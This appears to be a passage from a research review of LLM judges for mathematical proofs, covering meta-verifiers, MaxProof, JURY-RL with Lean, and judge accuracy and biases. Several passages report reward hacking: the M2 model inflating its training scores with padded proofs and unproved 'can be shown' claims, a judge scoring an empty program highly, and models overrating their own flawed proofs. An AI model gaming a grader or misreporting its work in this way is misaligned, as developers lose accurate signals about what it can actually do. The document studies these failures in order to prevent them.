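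A judge can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score of 0 but justifying it with an error that doesn't exist, just as a solution can reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. Multiplying the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the judge's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so the judge may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier grades highly.

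The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work. If the format is right, its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality of the self-assessment depends on whether its score agrees with the judge's and whether the errors it reports are real. If the model writes a worthless proof, it can earn a reward of 0.24 by correctly scoring it 0, but it earns nothing if it scores it 1. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns the full reward of 1. Without this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found mistakes.

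As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The judge reads each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every report of an error. If the meta-verifier confirms enough reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no errors, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases are discarded or go to a human expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. In spot checks, its labels agreed well with experts' labels, but the method can't catch a type of error that the judge misses every time. A proof with such an error would enter the judge's training data as correct and reinforce the blind spot.

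For the hardest problems, the model starts with 64 proofs and reads each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 readings before the first revision. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passes all 64 readings. If each reading had a 1% chance of wrongly finding an error, a correct proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same procedure with 128 initial proofs, which doubles the first round to 8,192 readings.

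Human experts graded the final proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. This is good evidence that a judge without an answer key can guide a model to correct proofs, at least with a lot of computation and on competition problems that are known to have solutions.

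### MaxProof: accepting only what every judge accepts

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M3 model to write proofs. MiniMax's blog post of the same name says the design was a response to a failure in training the previous model, M2, which used a single judge with a grading rubric. M2's training scores kept rising, but an independent grader showed that part of the improvement was false. The share of proofs with a high training score and a low independent score grew from 2.9% to 8.0%.

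The proofs also grew from an average of 3,500 characters to 10,000, and most came to use headings such as "Step 1" and "Verification". At difficult points, the model often wrote that something "can be shown" without proving it. MiniMax concludes that a judge used for training should above all accept few wrong proofs, even if it then rejects more correct ones.

For M3, the reward calculation has four stages:

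1. Simple rules give a score of 0 to obviously abnormal output, such as an excessively long solution.
2. A language model rewrites the proof in a standard format, so that the judges can't reward a particular style.
3. Three judges, built from two different models, score the proof from 0 to 1. Some use a grading rubric and others have to find the errors without one.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

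If the judges give a proof 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, it earns 0.2 rather than the average, 0.63. MiniMax also drops groups of attempts whose scores hardly differ, because the differences may be noise.

The reward still depends partly on human solutions, which MiniMax collected for its training problems and used to prepare the rubrics. It couldn't do this for an unsolved problem. The rewriting stage is also a risk, because a model that tidies up a proof might repair a gap in it. MiniMax found that judges, too, sometimes filled in missing steps themselves. It reports that telling them to separate what the proof contains from what they inferred brought some of the largest gains.

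When M3 solves a problem, it writes 32 proofs, reads each four times and revises the best ones for up to ten rounds. The search can stop early only if at least two proofs pass all their readings, because a single perfect score might be a mistake. The remaining proofs are then compared in pairs and eliminated until one is left. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report 35 out of 42 points on IMO 2025 and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad, both above the gold-medal threshold. These scores reflect the training and the search together, so they don't show how much the strict reward contributed.

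### Turning one word into a reward

These systems spend a lot of computing on each verdict. Shen and colleagues use only the probabilities that the judge gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, so the judge doesn't have to write anything. The reward is

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), where u = (log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ

If r is below a threshold, it becomes 0. The parameter τ controls how sharply the reward responds to the judge's confidence. For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the reward is 0.67 with τ = 1 and 0.8 with τ = 0.5.

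Shen and colleagues first trained Galactica-125M, a very small model, to solve grade-school problems by writing short Python programs. The judge read the programs without running them. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 30.5% after training with the real answer keys and 29.2% after training on the same problems with the judge alone. Training with the judge on a set of 385,000 problems without confirmed answers gave 33.1%. The judge was therefore almost as useful as the key on the same problems, and its advantage was that it could be used on more problems. Using GPT-4's answers as keys for the larger set gave a higher accuracy of 36.0%.

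The results on AIME problems were more favourable to the judge. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 12.4% across three years of the competition before training, 12.3% after training with real answer keys, and 13.9% after training with the judge on the same 919 problems. Adding about 14,000 problems for the judge to grade raised this to 15.6%, and also using real keys for the original 919 raised it to 17.5%.

Training with the judge alone sometimes failed completely. In one example, the model returned only the function heading and problem text it had been given, yet the judge scored this empty program well above a serious but incorrect attempt. Mixing in problems with real answer keys prevented this failure in these experiments, so a developer with even a small set of reliable answers should probably keep using it alongside the judge.

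### Formal proof checking

With a proof checker, the final check doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Lean, the most widely used proof checker in this research, is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The language model that writes a proof doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs however convincing they look.

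Before Lean can check anything, someone has to translate the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement. In an example from Chen, Fu and colleagues, the task is to find the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive numbers x and y with 3x + 4y < 72, and the proposed answer is 1152. The Lean statement is that 1152 is the smallest upper bound of the set of values the expression can take. The proof shows that x = 8 and y = 6 give 1152, and that no permitted values give more.

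The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If the translation said only that the expression *can equal* the proposed answer, Lean could also prove the statement for 1000, and a wrong answer would pass with a valid proof. Even the actual translation changes the problem slightly, because it replaces the maximum with the smallest upper bound. The two are the same here, but in another problem the expression might approach the bound without reaching it.

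A failed check is also ambiguous, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may have failed, or the model may not have found a proof. Chen, Fu and colleagues' system verified only about 30% of correct answers with one attempt at a proof, but almost 90% with 16 attempts.

### JURY-RL: voting first, then proving

Proving every answer would take a lot of computation, so Chen, Fu and colleagues have the model attempt each problem eight times and try to prove only the most common answer. One language model writes up to eight translations into Lean, a second checks whether they match the original problem, and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. If any attempt succeeds, every trace with that answer gets a reward of 1.

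The translation step was the main source of error. It produced a statement that Lean could read for 95.4% of problems on MATH-500, but only 66.7% on AIME 2025. When Lean can't read a statement, the system only loses a chance to verify an answer. Unfaithful translations are more serious, because they can lead the system to reward a wrong answer. Among the translations that the second model approved, about 12% were unfaithful on MATH-500 and 18% to 20% on two other datasets. As a result, 15.5% of the answers that the whole system accepted in training were wrong, although every one had a valid Lean proof. When a 72B language model was used as a judge instead, about 24.1% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

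If the system finds no proof of the most common answer, it withholds the reward from that answer and gives each of the others a small reward or penalty, depending on how many attempts agree on it. In an example with eight attempts, the four that give the most common answer get −0.025 each, the three that share another answer get +0.108 each, and the one with a unique answer gets −0.225. The system has no evidence that the second most common answer is right either. When the most common answer was wrong, about four-fifths of the groups of attempts contained no correct one. The method probably helps mainly by keeping the model's answers varied, and it did only slightly better than giving no reward when no proof was found.

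The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five sets of maths problems, calculated from the results for each set.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Majority vote | 34.9 | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| Language model as judge | 37.3 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| JURY-RL | 39.1 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Real answer key | 38.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |

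JURY-RL did better than the majority vote and the LLM judge on all three models, and its results came close to those from the real answer key. Even the majority vote improved every model considerably, perhaps because the training problems came from MATH, where the most common answer is often right.

One comparison in the paper is a reason for caution about small differences. Chen, Fu and colleagues also tried rewarding the most common answer when Lean couldn't verify it. By their definitions, this is the same as plain majority voting, because the most common answer earns a reward of 1 either way. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.8% on AMC problems with this version and 38.7% with plain voting. The gap must come from chance, the choice of checkpoint or some other difference in the set-up, and any of these could also produce a lead of one or two points.

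The Lean check initially tripled the time per training step, from about 100 to 300 seconds, while the language-model judge brought it to 180. The extra time decreases during training because the system stores its results and the model's answers start to repeat.

JURY-RL also doesn't check the model's own reasoning. A separate model writes the proof in Lean, and the proof shows only that the answer is right, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward.

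## How accurately LLM judges grade mathematics

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers have it grade solutions that people have already graded. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, credit MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark, with establishing strong language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Picking the better answer is of limited use for filtering, because both may be wrong. Most recent tests on mathematics therefore have the judge grade one solution at a time, either as pass or fail or with a score. The solutions are mostly olympiad or university proofs.

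### Why overall accuracy misleads

A judge's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong solutions that it passes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct solutions that it fails. Overall accuracy combines the two, and when most solutions are wrong, it depends little on how the judge grades the correct ones. Suppose 10 of 100 proofs are correct. The table compares a judge that fails every proof with one that reads the proofs and makes some mistakes.

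| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads the proofs | 9 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 87% | 88% | 0.51 |

The judge that fails everything has the higher accuracy, but it is useless as a filter. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

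κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge would agree with the human graders if it passed the same number of proofs at random. The second judge passes 21 of the 100 proofs and the human graders pass 10, so chance agreement is 0.21 × 0.10 + 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.732. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732), or 0.51.

On real proofs, a judge can also agree with human graders most of the time without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judging on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). A judge that failed every solution would agree with the human verdicts 71.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed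 85.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68.

In one extreme case, Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 incorrect attempts at two of the hardest problems from the 2025 US olympiad. It passed seven of them, so its accuracy was 85%, but a developer who kept the proofs it accepted would have had a dataset with no correct proofs.

When judges award points from 0 to 7, researchers often report *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A score six points off therefore carries 36 times the penalty of a score one point off.

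### The limits of human grades

Human graders also make mistakes, and this limits how well any judge can score. Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 proofs from their corpus. With a majority vote over five readings, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human graders matched each other. Since each grader errs an estimated 5% of the time, even a perfect judge would match only 95% of the verdicts. A judge with a true accuracy of a would match

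0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)

of them, which puts GPT-5's true accuracy at about 95%. However, this assumes that GPT-5 and the human graders make independent mistakes. If they tend to overlook the same subtle gaps, the true figure is lower.

Human graders agree less when they judge more than the final result. Schmitt and colleagues compared mathematicians' grades for 18 research-level questions. The graders agreed in 93.7% of comparisons on whether the end result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts grade the 48 resulting solutions. The experts gave the same score in 58% of cases and scores within one point of each other in 85%. The quadratic weighted kappa between them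 was 0.76.

A judge can also do well on a benchmark by picking up on superficial features. Mahdavi and colleagues converted the problems and proofs in the corpus into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, and trained a small classifier on them. It reached 75.3% accuracy on the 292 test proofs, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet at 70.6%, although it could hardly have followed the arguments. Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36% of these proofs are correct, so a judge that failed every proof would score about 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

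To rule out such shortcuts, Mahdavi and colleagues also used 19 hard problems with known answers and balanced the solutions so that half had the right answer. Of the solutions that Qwen3-30B accepted, 60% had the right answer, not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. GPT-OSS-120B reached 86%, but it accepted only half of the solutions with right answers.

### Results without a reference solution

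In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested two frontier models and four smaller open ones as judges of olympiad proofs from three collections, including IMO-GradingBench. The judges saw only the problem and the proof, and a proof scored on the 0–7 scale counted as correct only if it had full marks. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while their false rejection rate differed by only 1.1 percentage points.

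Judges do much worse on advanced mathematics. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctoral-level training graded 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, textbooks and doctoral exams. The table shows how often several judges made each type of mistake, in per cent. The last column gives the share of invalid proofs that a judge rejected for reasons that matched the experts' analysis.

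| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1 | 26.7 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 29.4 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 33.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 51.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every valid proof, but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was much stricter but still accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs. If one proof in five were valid, only about 42% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be valid. It also rejected many invalid proofs for reasons the experts did not share, so some of its correct verdicts were partly luck.

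These rates are higher than a developer should expect on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed. GPT-OSS-120B's results show how much the rate depends on the test. Grayzel ran it on all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench and also gave it a reference solution. Its precision and recall there imply that it accepted about 18% of the solutions that human graders had failed. On Kong and colleagues' proofs, without a reference solution, it accepted 61%.

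A more favourable result comes from *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of research-level theorems in theoretical computer science. One author checked ten proofs that GPT-5.5 had written and LLM verification had accepted, and all ten were correct. The sample is very small. If only 74% of accepted proofs were correct, a sample of ten would still be all correct about 5% of the time. The check didn't measure how many correct proofs the verification rejected.

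Two judges with similar overall accuracy may miss different errors. Li and colleagues planted four types of error in answers to questions from six sources, including GSM8K, and had judges choose between each flawed answer and a sound one. On a set of 245 difficult items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 80.5% of the time. But when the flaw was an omission, Sonnet was right 59.2% of the time and Haiku 70.5%. Most of these questions aren't mathematical, so the figures may not carry over to proofs. Still, a missing case is a common flaw in proofs, and a developer can't tell from overall accuracy how often a judge would notice one.

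### Stronger judges and longer reasoning

Without a reference solution, a stronger judge can be much more accurate. In tests by Naik and colleagues, the best model's balanced accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than the worst's. Dekoninck and colleagues found that a single verdict from GPT-5 was right 89.3% of the time, 28 points more than one from GPT-4.1.

When judges were given a reference solution, Grayzel found no clear advantage for the more expensive models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdicts 85.1% of the time, averaged over four runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time in a single run. Grading all 200 solutions cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus. The ranking of the cheap judges also changed between collections. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest kappa of three judges on IMO-GradingBench, at 0.60, and the highest on another set of competition proofs,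 at 0.73. Developers choosing a judge should therefore test the candidates on proofs similar to their own.

More reasoning makes some judges more accurate, but not all. When Grayzel raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 tokens per proof to 10,400, the cost quadrupled but its agreement with people stayed at 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. Naik and colleagues also got their best balanced accuracy from Gemini at its low reasoning setting, but more reasoning made every model they tested more consistent from one reading to the next.

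Training can make a weak judge much more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8B model on the human verdicts in their corpus, which raised its accuracy on the test proofs from 70.7% to 83.8%. The training and test proofs came from the same source, so the gain would probably be smaller on proofs from other sources. Kong and colleagues trained a 35B model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for both correct verdicts and correct explanations of them. On 94 new proofs, the trained judge accepted 81.4% of the valid ones and rejected 77.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected slightly more of the invalid proofs (80.0%) but accepted only 63.2% of the valid ones.

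### Reference solutions and rubrics

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether eight judges graded proofs more accurately when given a correct proof for comparison. None of the judges improved by a statistically significant amount. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7. The 8B model that the researchers had not trained gained the most, while GPT-5 lost 0.3 points.

Mahdavi and colleagues added a grading rubric to the judge's instructions. On one collection of competition proofs, the rubric raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 39% to 61% for Qwen3-30B, but only from 74% to 80% for the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On a harder collection, it changed this share by no more than two points for either model. GPT-5's mistakes on the 48 olympiad attempts persisted when it had a reference solution.

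A reference therefore seems to help weaker judges most. This would also explain why Grayzel's cheap judges graded about as well as the frontier models, while the smaller models in Naik and colleagues' tests, which had no reference, did worse. Grayzel suggests that a reference leaves the judge with less to work out itself. But some models are too weak to use one. Ospanov and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini graded better without a reference solution and marking scheme, because when given them, the models often failed to follow the solution and made things up.

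For partial credit, a marking scheme matters more. It sets out how many points each part of the proof is worth, which the judge would otherwise have to guess. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests, quadratic weighted kappa rose by an average of 0.06 when judges had a reference and a marking scheme. The best judge reached 0.53 without them, and no judge reached 0.70 even with them.

### Prompts

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Mahdavi and colleagues compared three prompts on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, most of which were wrong. The general prompt has the judge review each step and stop at the first error. The corpus prompt, from Dekoninck and colleagues, lists acceptable omissions. The strict prompt requires a rigorous justification for every step and does not allow the judge to fill gaps itself. The table gives each judge's precision and recall,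 in per cent, for a majority vote of five verdicts.

| Prompt | Qwen3-30B, precision | Qwen3-30B, recall | GPT-OSS-120B, precision | GPT-OSS-120B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3 | 99.9 | 41.8 | 95.5 |
| Corpus | 22.9 | 100.0 | 46.3 | 99.2 |
| Strict | 57.6 | 87.1 | 94.1 | 45.1 |

With the strict prompt, nearly all the proofs that GPT-OSS-120B accepted were correct, but it rejected more than half of all correct proofs. A developer with plenty of proofs might accept that loss. Naik and colleagues' tests gave equal weight to accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones, and there a version of the same prompt caused the largest drops in balanced accuracy, up to 27.3% for GPT-5.2.

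Naik and colleagues then had Claude Code, a programming agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The search produced 12 prompts, each with a different approach, such as looking for false lemmas or checking whether each conclusion follows. For 137 of the proofs, the judge found the right error with at least one of the prompts. No single prompt came close to that total. With the strictest, which instructed the judge to assume that the proof was wrong, it found the right error in 108 proofs.

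These prompts rejected too many correct proofs to serve as a filter, which led to a second search for a combination that would also accept correct ones. The resulting combination collects 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are positive. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. Running the best single prompt 12 times didn't work as well, and merging all the prompts into one was no better than an ordinary prompt. Much of the gain evidently comes from the variety of separate checks.

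### Repeated verdicts

Taking a majority vote over several readings by the same judge usually raises accuracy by a few percentage points. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, voting over five readings raised GPT-5's accuracy from 89.3% to 90.8% and the trained 8B judge's from 83.8% to 88.1%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 64.4% to 63.6%. GPT-5 still accepted flawed olympiad attempts even with a vote of five.

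Requiring every reading to be positive works better for judges that are too lenient. Grayzel had GPT-OSS-120B read each proof three times. Its verdicts agreed with people's 84.7% of the time under majority voting and 88.8% when all three readings had to pass the proof. Kong and colleagues required eight positive readings from their trained judge, which raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. That is a small loss for a filter, although the test had only 94 proofs.

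The choice between a majority vote and unanimity also arises when the judges are different models. Human graders passed 341 of the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench and failed the other 659. By Grayzel's figures, a majority of three cheap judges accepted about 311 of the passing solutions and 107 of the failing ones. When all three had to agree, they accepted about 265 passing solutions and 45 failing ones. Of those 45, 32 were near misses that the human grader had given 4 or 5 points. The judges could not give those scores because they could only award 0, 1, 6 or 7.

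Ospanov and colleagues found a better way than majority voting to use repeated readings when a reference solution is available. Their method, MABGrader, has a model write a defence of each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair these defences are, returning more often to the promising ones. With 16 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.41 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66.

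The probabilities a judge gives to possible scores also contain more information than the single score it writes. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) average the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. If a judge gives 60% probability to a score of 12 and 40% to 15, the result is 13.2. On computer tasks in a terminal, the judge picked the better of two attempts 77.5% of the time with a 20-level scale, compared with 73.1% at the coarsest setting. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. In mathematics, Kwok and colleagues used the scores only as a training reward, which made learning on MATH about 1.1 times as efficient.

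### Whether checking is easier than solving

Checking a proof seems easier than finding one, because the judge only has to follow an existing argument. Kong and colleagues had each of 11 models write proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and judge 91 proofs written by itself or other models. GPT-OSS-120B proved only 5.7% of the problems but accepted 95.9% of the valid proofs. That acceptance rate isn't evidence of understanding, because a judge that accepts every proof would accept 100% of them. GPT-OSS-120B rejected only 32.5% of the invalid proofs for the right reason.

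Across the 11 models, the better ones at writing proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both). They tended to be worse at accepting valid proofs (−0.49), so they were generally stricter graders. Rejecting invalid proofs is the more important skill for a filter, and a model tends to do it badly when it can't solve the problem itself.

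Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to make a model a reliable judge of its proofs, though. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 50.8% of the problems and rejected 47.2% of the invalid proofs, while GLM-5.2 proved 36.0% and rejected 58.5%. In the full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 passed 25 with structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, although it rarely made such errors in its own proofs. When it rejected a valid proof, it had almost always mistaken a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation for a serious error.

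Naik and colleagues found two common ways that judges come to accept flawed proofs. In one, the judge repeats the faulty reasoning and agrees with it. In the other, it works out the missing part of the argument itself and then passes the proof as if the author had supplied it. Judges that are better at solving problems could make the second mistake more often, since they can fill more gaps. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts makes use of this habit by asking the judge to repair the proof and to fail it if it needed any repairs.

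One real error is enough to reject a proof, but to accept one, the judge has to be right about every step. Even rare false objections therefore add up over a long proof. For example, when Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge each step in turn and accept only proofs that passed every check, precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 78.5% to 36.4%.

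LLM judges have the most trouble catching mistakes that they are prone to make themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as judges of their own and each other's proofs, and three were least accurate when judging their own. A developer who uses one model both to write and to filter proofs therefore can't assume it will be as accurate as it is on other models' proofs.

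## Where LLM judges err systematically

An LLM judge makes random errors, which vary from one reading of a solution to the next, and biased errors, which go in the same direction every time. Averaging several readings reduces the random errors but leaves the bias. Suppose a judge's scores are b points too high on average and vary randomly around that level with standard deviation σ. After averaging n independent readings, the mean squared error is

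b² + σ²/n

Suppose an LLM judge scores olympiad proofs on a 0–7 scale with a systematic error (b) of 1.5 points and a random error whose standard deviation (σ) is 2 points. If we average n independent readings of a proof, the typical error is √(b² + σ²/n), which is 2.5 points with one reading and 1.6 with 16. More readings can't bring it below 1.5, because averaging reduces only the random error.

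Ospanov and colleagues measured this kind of bias on their 48 olympiad solutions with inserted errors. In a single reading, Gemini 3 Pro gave on average 1.35 points more than the human graders, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 points more. With a majority vote over 16 readings, the figures were 1.38 and 2.15. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 points less than the human graders in a single reading and 0.62 less after the vote.

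### Order of presentation

Order bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a solution because of its position in the prompt. It matters when a judge compares solutions, as in the knockout rounds that MiniMax uses to choose a final proof. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with four judges and 1,200 pairs of summaries per judge. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed their choice in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

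The direction of the bias depends on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. A correct proof and a nearly correct one would be such a pair.

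Judges that score responses separately are also affected by the order of the items in a grading rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed order with rankings from a balanced mix of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested, the top response differed between the two in 21% to 38% of cases.

All these tests used open-ended text. Li and colleagues' work is a little closer to mathematics, since about a sixth of the questions in their main collection come from GSM8K. On a hard subset of 139 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the sound answer 76.3% of the time, but it chose that answer in both presentation orders for only 71.2% of the pairs. These figures imply that its verdict depended on the order in about 10% of pairs, compared with about 25% for GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues don't give separate results for the maths questions.

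### Length and style

Length bias is the tendency to favour longer solutions regardless of their content. To test for it, Li and colleagues padded the flawed answer in each pair to about twice its length. For comparison, they rewrote both answers in a more formal style without changing the length much. On 245 difficult items, Llama-3.3-70B chose the sound answer both before and after the change 73.9% of the time for the formal rewrite, but only 32.2% of the time for the padding. If both tests used the same items, padding alone turned a right verdict into a wrong one on at least 40% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% on both tests, so padding evidently affects some judges much less than others. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because every item in this set had already misled at least one judge.

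In mathematics, the evidence that LLM judges score longer answers higher is indirect. The proofs written by MiniMax's M2 nearly tripled in length during training against a single judge, but their style changed too, so the judge may not have been rewarding length.

Style bias is a tendency to accept a solution because it sounds confident or looks like competent mathematics. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined how o4-mini judged reasoning steps that the researchers had altered. Procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were more common in the altered steps it accepted, while fractions, roots and other expressions that a reader can check were more common in those it caught. This correlation does not establish style bias, because vague steps may simply be harder to refute.

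Style can also distort the tests used to evaluate judges. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if its text contains a row of three hyphens and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. The rule was right for 65.1% of the 292 test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the other models, separate sections with rows of hyphens. The rule is only about one percentage point better than rejecting every proof, but a judge trained on such data could learn the same shortcut.

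### Leniency when the final answer looks right

Developers may use a judge to find false positives among solutions that passed an answer filter. Answer anchoring makes judges less useful for this, because they are more likely to accept flawed reasoning when the final answer looks right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested three judges on 720 correct solutions to competition and school exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program edited the reasoning and the final answer separately, and each judge's verdict was the majority of three readings. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

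| Version of the solution | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number in the middle changed | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |

Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning and putting the answer back also made little difference. The two larger judges accepted a solution more often when the program had changed the answer everywhere in it, so that the steps matched the wrong result, than when only the final answer was wrong.

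The edits to the reasoning were mild. A changed number that later steps don't use is close to a typing error, and a long solution may establish its answer well before the last quarter, so the experiment doesn't show how these judges would treat a false lemma. However, Taşaltı and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which frontier judges rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that paired valid answers with invalid reasoning.

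Wen and colleagues used R1-distill as the judge when they concluded that reinforcement learning makes reasoning sounder. The judge's leniency makes the size of that improvement less certain. Taşaltı and colleagues, using Qwen3.6 as the judge, found an average gap between pass@N and verified pass@N of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family Wen and colleagues compared, but only 4.1 points for newer models. The newer models may reason better, but the gap would also be small if the judge's verdicts depended mostly on the final answer.

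### Solutions by the judge itself or by similar models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own solutions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 500 MATH problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution 86% of the time when that solution was wrong and another model's was correct. Most of its self-preference was justified, though, because when only one solution was correct and it chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time.

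A judge that can't solve a problem may be misled by another model's wrong solution as easily as by its own. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own wrong solution with another model's and measured how much less the judge favoured it. On MATH, this control reduced the measured self-preference by 99% on average, and seven of the 11 judges had no excess preference for their own work. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong solutions by 20 percentage points, but this figure is based on only 20 examples.

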